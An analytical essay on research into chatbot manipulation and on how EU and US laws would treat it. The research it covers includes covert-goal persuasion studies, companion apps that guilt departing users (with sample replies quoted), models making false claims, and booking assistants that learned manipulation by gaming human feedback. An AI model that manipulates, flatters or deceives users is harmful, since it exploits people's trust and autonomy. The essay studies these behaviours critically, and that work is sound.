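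Both versions of the model also hid their goal. Under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, both arguably manipulated people, so the experiment compared more manipulation with less.

Individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so this does not show that guilt trips backfire. Researchers would have to assign the cues at random to separate the two explanations.

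The percentages of answers with cues are also approximate, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number, because the same judge produced both.

Participants in the policy experiments did not seem to mind the extra manipulation. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the model told to manipulate them at 4.24 on average, and that of the other version at 4.25.

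### Differences between subjects and countries

The model had its largest effects in finance, perhaps because people could ask it about details the cards didn't explain. More of them also staked their bonus after talking to it. The bonus could double, stay the same or halve, so staking it was not obviously a mistake, and the result is clearer evidence of influence than of harm.

In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions and the policy cards resembled search results. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which the researchers think may reflect its safety training.

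Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or part with money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The British and American results differed significantly in only 5 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's appendix. All these comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read cards, so they do not show where the model itself was most effective. They do show that the countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole, which is a good reason to test in more than one country.

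### Companion chatbots that do not want to say goodbye

None of these experiments involved a companion chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps by having a language model say goodbye to them after four exchanges. They found emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

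A sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. The abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 replies, but that figure excludes Flourish. The rate for all six apps is 31%.

Flourish shows that a companion app does not have to plead with departing users, but it is less clear why the other five do. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras. Any of these differences could matter. Character.ai advertises user-created characters, so some of its possessive replies may come from a role that a user wrote.

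The rates apply only when someone says goodbye, and most people leave without doing so. In three collections of real conversations, 12% to 23% of the conversations contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones, so the most engaged users encounter the tactic most often.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot they had built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later survey, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

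| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (separate survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (a plainer one in the survey) | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Claims to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
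| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the friendly goodbye did. They increased engagement by up to 14 times, according to the abstract. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote back to the friendly goodbye. The most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

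The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants responded to a manipulative message from the chatbot. In about 75% of them, participants repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they answered politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

The lack of guilt is less surprising given that users had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Mike could make Janice feel guilty about New York because he was her father. The experiment cannot rule out that someone who has talked to the same companion for a year would react more as Janice did.

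### What users recognise

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But readers in his own survey rated the message as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so many of them noticed something. The message still did not make them more inclined to quit the app.

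Noticing manipulation may offer some protection against it. In a summary published for a talk in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues reported that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less likely to keep talking out of curiosity. Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment had suggested, by contrast, that praise works even on people who know it is empty. Both results could hold if recognizing the tactic weakens curiosity more than it weakens the pleasure of a compliment, but nobody has tested the two together.

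Shi and colleagues looked more closely at which dark patterns people recognise, showing 34 participants a manipulative and a neutral answer for each of the study's 11 types. Participants readily noticed answers that broke a strong social norm, such as those in which the chatbot claimed professional authority or turned the conversation sexual. They also noticed commercial bias, intrusive questions and excessive confidence. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement.

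Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but some accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. This complicates tests that treat users' approval as evidence that an answer is harmless.

People probably miss more manipulation in real conversations than the participants did, because the participants could compare each manipulative answer with a neutral one. A sample of 34 is also too small to show how often people miss it.

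### Political persuasion and personalisation

The farewell experiment tested short emotional appeals, while *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied longer arguments about politics. Its three experiments covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people of a particular position, then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, opinions moved by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

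Personalisation added very little. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's opinion and their reasons for it, training models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age and party, and using such details to choose among possible replies. These methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot needs only a few facts about someone to find an irresistible argument. It is weaker evidence against persuasion profiles like those of Kaptein's shop, because those profiles used a customer's past purchases, while these models had demographic details and one conversation. The models without personal details could also adapt to what participants wrote, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding those details.

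Facts, or apparent facts, mattered more. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the participant's moral values.

The additional claims were often false, which makes this less like rational persuasion than it sounds. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

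Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the models down. At full speed, models changed opinions more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the models to the length and pace of the debaters' messages, the models lost their advantage over coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

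Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Someone who changes her mind because of a false statistic has responded to a reason, though a bad one. Under Klenk's account, the answer depends on whether the person who instructed the model cared if the reasons were good. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers the false claims more directly, since it includes misrepresenting information.

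### Choosing a neutral conversation

A conversation has no neutral version as obvious as a screen with two equal buttons, and each possible comparison measures something different.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference measures | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about an unrelated subject | The total effect of the persuasive conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
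| One-sided text on the same subject | What the conversation adds to reading | Akbulut and colleagues; part of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| A model that argues for the same side honestly | What manipulative techniques add | Approximately, non-explicit steering in Akbulut and colleagues |
| A balanced discussion of the same subject | What taking a side adds | None of the studies with people |

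Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a risky fund, and the chatbot frightens her into buying it. The conversation has a large effect compared with a chat about gardening, but much of that effect may come from ordinary information about the fund. The effect is smaller when the comparison is a one-sided brochure, because the brochure also pushes her towards the fund. Measuring what the fear added would require a comparison with an honest salesman.

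The third comparison is therefore probably the most useful for regulators, because laws against manipulation usually allow honest advocacy. For a chatbot that people ask for advice, a balanced discussion may be a better standard, since users do not expect an adviser to take a side secretly. Akbulut and colleagues did test instructions to help people reach their own decision, but only on simulated users. With those instructions, 1.9% of the model's answers contained manipulative cues, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The last two rates were each more than twice as high as with real people, which is another reason to be cautious about simulated users.

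In the farewell experiment, Jessie said a friendly goodbye by wishing people "a calm and peaceful day", which gave them nothing to answer, while several of the manipulative replies asked a question or hinted at more to come. Some of the extra time may therefore come from the habit of replying when spoken to. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for the next day, would have made a useful second comparison.

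### Varied answers and real stakes

To handle the variety of chatbot answers, De Freitas and colleagues fixed the one message they wanted to test and let the rest of the conversation vary. This makes their experiment the most similar to a test of two screens, and it shows clearly that the farewell message caused the difference. But a real companion app would adapt its plea to the conversation, which might make it more or less effective.

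Akbulut and colleagues fixed only the instructions, as both political studies did. The resulting conversations are more realistic, but each participant received a different mixture of arguments, flattery and pressure. The experiments show that the instructions had an effect, but researchers have to work out from the transcripts which part of the conversation caused it. Slowing the models down was a good test of one such explanation, though it changed both the length and the speed of messages.

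Most of the studies measured some real behaviour, but the stakes were low. Jessie's users gave up a minute or two of their time. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Measuring low-stakes behaviour is still better than measuring only opinions, because opinions can predict actions poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with a model made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

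Researchers also cannot ethically trick people into losing their savings, so Akbulut and colleagues treat changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm. Regulators could show harm more easily in the Amazon and Epic cases because customers had already lost money.

### What short conversations miss

The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

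That is reassuring about a chatbot someone talks to once, but it is little evidence about a companion someone talks to every evening, because each conversation could renew the effect of the last. People might also get used to the tactics and stop responding, as some consumers did with scarcity messages on travel websites. De Freitas and colleagues found that the promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. The tactic therefore works without a long relationship, but 15 minutes is too short to show what a long relationship would add.

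A few studies have lasted for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. According to the paper, these changes could also have come from holidays or the time of year, because everyone in the study used a chatbot.

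*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism of this four-week study. It also notes that people who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers had not assigned the amount of time at random, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

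The four-week study also did not test manipulation, because it compared kinds of use rather than a chatbot that pleads with users to stay and one that says good night. A direct test would assign new users of a companion app to one version or the other and follow them for several months. The companies that run the apps could do this most easily, since they already control what the chatbot says and can see who returns.

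## Laws on manipulation by chatbots, 2024–2026

The European Union banned some manipulation by AI systems in its AI Act, which became law in 2024, before researchers published any of these experiments. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. American states began with modest rules for companion chatbots, but New York's latest law is in some ways stricter than the European ban. The easiest way to compare the laws is to apply each one to a companion chatbot that answers an adult's goodbye with "You're leaving already?", and then to one that says the same to a child.

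### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets four conditions. The system must:

1. use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
2. have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. cause them, as a result, to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
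4. cause significant harm to them or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

The second and third conditions closely follow the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which has no equivalent of the fourth. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Although the word "purposefully" seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate people, the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, also cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Commission mentions that a system may learn to do this from its training data or by gaming human feedback. Williams and colleagues' models did the latter with their simulated users. Under this reading, a company could not defend the guilt-inducing reply just by showing that nobody wrote it. The technique does not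 have to be hidden either, because the Act's preamble states that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it.

An authority could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment to show that the reply changes behaviour. It would be harder to show that the reply impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. An adult who knows she is talking to a program has all the information she needs, and the guilt only makes her less willing to act on it. The authority would have a better case if the user believed that the chatbot was really hurt.

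The case would probably fail on the fourth condition, because less than half a minute of extra conversation is not significant harm. The preamble does allow for harm that accumulates over time, and one example in the guidelines is a companion chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour. But the authority would then need evidence that the chatbot's pleas had helped make the user dependent, and no experiment has lasted long enough to provide it.

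If the user is a child, the authority could use Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This provision does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so the authority would not need to argue about how guilt affects a child's reasoning. The system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The provision is less helpful for a lonely adult, because the guidelines do not treat loneliness by itself as a specific social situation.

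BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". That seems fair for companion chatbots, whose effect on any one day may be tiny.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which other companies can build into their own chatbots. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and "harmful manipulation".

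The code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

This is closer to Google DeepMind's threshold for misuse than to Article 5. A popular chatbot reaches a large population, but "strategic" suggests a plan, and a user can see the guilt-inducing reply. A developer could thoroughly test whether its model can swing an election without learning how the model responds when a user says goodbye.

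### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. On 17 September the Commission proposed one for minors as part of the EU KIDS Act. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would also limit under-15s' ability to open their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

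Article 14 would apply to AI companions and to general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. They would have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, and all but small companies would have to monitor those risks afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently, and opting out would have to be easy. These last rules resemble those for cookie notices and subscriptions.

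Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the article more narrowly, as a rule against designs that turn companionship into dependency. The difference matters because a child may confide in a chatbot and find comfort in it without obvious harm.

Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them she may rely on the chatbot instead of people. He places the grey area where regular use turns into reliance, for example when a chatbot acts upset because the child is leaving. The guilt-inducing farewell is therefore one of the easier cases under Article 14, and an authority would not have to prove that it harmed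 anyone.

The design would still have to be shown "likely" to create dependency, and the provider would have to predict this before release. A test lasting a few days cannot measure dependency that develops over months. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Even the four-week trial left it unclear whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier.

The limit on memory also has a drawback. According to the proposal's preamble, memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that keeps no record of them may misinterpret what she says the next day. The safety exception covers this case, but the provider will have to decide in advance which disclosures a chatbot should remember, and some are ambiguous. A remark about skipping lunch, for example, could be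 a sign of an eating disorder or of a busy day.

Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can make a model agreeable and apparently affectionate. The article covers a system's behaviour whatever caused it, which makes the omission less serious. But a company could block the most obvious pleas and still reward its model for long conversations, and the model might then learn subtler tactics, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. A rule on behaviour would help only if somebody noticed the new tactics, which a rule on training might have prevented.

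### Disclosure laws in New York and California

ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) summarises the law on AI companions that New York enacted in May 2025. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and tell users they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

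California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. Eichen and Leong's paper *Adam's Law* (2026) lists three additional duties that apply when a company knows a user is a minor: to say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

These laws still allow a chatbot that has disclosed that it is an AI to tell adults and children it is sad to see them go. Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment is a reason to doubt that disclosure protects people from this kind of influence. The break reminder does not help much either, because a child who says goodbye has already decided to take a break.

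More states soon passed laws, some of which address manipulation directly. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026, although nine of the laws do not take effect until 2027. Ten impose extra duties for minors, which generally include reasonable measures to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency, and to avoid rewarding children with points for staying longer. Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A strict reading could rule out most companion chatbots for minors, since a language model can produce almost any sentence.

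On 10 September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with the much longer list in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of it applies from July 2027. Companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must assess the risks before release, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default. Companies must also determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, and a user's claim to be an adult will probably not be enough.

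### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies may not provide any of 12 "unsafe" features to minors. These include outputs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
- imply a personal relationship with the user;
- present the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals";
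- flatter the user;
- ask about her emotions without being prompted; or
- encourage her to keep secrets or isolate herself.

"You're leaving already?" is probably an emotional appeal, and "I exist solely for you" also implies a relationship. The attorney general would not have to show that anyone intended the reply, that the child stayed, or that it harmed her. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave and make them feel guilty to keep them longer. The lawmakers evidently had this kind of reply in mind.

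The law also protects many adults, because a company may provide the banned features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. The guilt-inducing reply is therefore unlawful even for an adult until the company has checked the user's age. The law covers nearly any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive answers in ordinary language, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

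Two parts of the law resemble legislation on dark patterns. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, much as the Commission could add to the proposed Digital Fairness Act's blacklist. The law's definition of deception covers outputs with the "capacity or tendency to deceive" even "credulous and unthinking minors", a standard much easier to meet than the FTC's test of what would mislead a reasonable consumer.

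Each violation can cost up to $25,000, but the law does not specify how to count violations. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Chai gave manipulative replies to 13.5% of goodbyes. If an app with the same rate received 1,000 goodbyes from children in New York, and each manipulative reply counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million.

The list's main weakness is that it also covers replies few people would object to. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports the Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be encouragement or illegal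 flattery.

New York's memory rule has the same problem. A chatbot may not use health or personal information that a child disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, it may be illegal for the chatbot to warn her. Unlike the KIDS Act, the rule has no exception for safety. The 2025 protocols for suicidal users remain in force, but a chatbot apparently could not draw on what a child had said the night before.

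### The FTC inquiry and the states' lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to carry out studies, so they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable, because the FTC's case against Amazon relied heavily on what people inside Amazon knew.

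The FTC would find it hard to bring a case over the farewell alone. The chatbot's claim to be hurt may be false, but it is less likely to mislead an adult who has just read that the chatbot is an AI. An unfairness case would require substantial injury, and the company would argue that anyone could avoid injury by closing the app. That argument is weaker for a young child, who may not understand that leaving won't hurt the chatbot, but the FTC would still need to identify the injury.

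States enforce their own consumer protection laws, and on 14 October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system is perfect. Florida had sued the company in June. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the eight suits also followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

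The harms in these suits are far more serious than being kept in a chat after saying goodbye, so injury should be easier to show. The states will probably find it harder to link a particular injury to the decision to make ChatGPT agreeable. If a court accepts their theory, sycophancy could count against a company under laws that don't mention chatbots.

### The case against broad rules

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) sets out the objections of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a need for regulation. But she thinks legislators are copying social media rules that did not work, such as age checks for everyone, and relying on vague definitions of harm and a "narrative" of online addiction. With nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, companies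 may also face conflicting duties in different states.

Ambrose would prefer a "child flag", a setting that parents switch on once per device to tell apps and websites that the user is underage. She also favours parental controls, disclosure of paid content, and standards for conversations about suicide. She advises against time limits set by law, bans on chatbots for minors, and "scapegoating" sycophancy.

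Her objection to vague rules is reasonable, and New York's law illustrates it. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools and may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. The worry about a patchwork of state laws is also reasonable, since California will judge a company largely by its precautions and New York by what its chatbot said.

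Parental controls are a less convincing protection against guilt-inducing farewells. Parents can limit how long a child spends with a chatbot, but they will seldom see how the chatbot responds when the child tries to leave on time. The child flag also depends on parents switching it on, and the research on cookie notices found that few people change a default.

Ambrose wants clear definitions with exceptions for products that pose little risk. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) concludes that separating chatbots sold as companions from those that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, which weakens the case for regulating only the first group. According to *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026), the legislature requested the study after two bills on companion chatbots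 and minors failed. A narrower law could instead ban specific conduct, such as replies that discourage a child from ending a conversation, without restricting harmless behavior such as encouragement.

### Proving a case about one farewell

The table applies the main laws to "You're leaving already?", assuming that the chatbot has disclosed that it is an AI.

| Law | Said to an adult | Said to a child | Hardest element to prove |
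|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Usually not covered | Unlawful only if serious harm is likely | Significant harm |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Not covered | Probably unlawful | That the design is likely to create dependency |
| New York (2025) and SB 243 | Lawful | Lawful | Neither law bans guilt |
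| SB 1119 | Lawful if the company has checked her age | Depends on the company's precautions | That the precautions were unreasonable |
| New York (2026) | Unlawful unless the company has checked her age | Probably unlawful | That the words are an emotional appeal |
| FTC and state consumer law | Probably lawful | Unclear | Substantial injury or a misleading claim |

The laws that require the least evidence about the user are the easiest to enforce. New York's attorney general needs little more than a transcript, while a European authority would have to show what happened to the user over months. A law that doesn't require proof of effects will also penalize some replies that did no harm, which is easier to justify when the users are children than when they are adults.

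Even a transcript may be hard to get. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that outsiders can study much of a social network by collecting what it shows people, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Researchers may have to ask users to donate their chats. An authority could open test accounts and say goodbye several hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but this would show only how the app responds to new users. A companion app may respond quite differently to a child who has talked to it for a year.

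California's audits and the monitoring required by the KIDS Act could fill part of this gap if auditors can examine real conversations as well as company policies. Companies may also have tested several farewells and recorded how long people stayed after each one. Those records would show the effect on behaviour more directly than an outside experiment, but not whether a child had become dependent.
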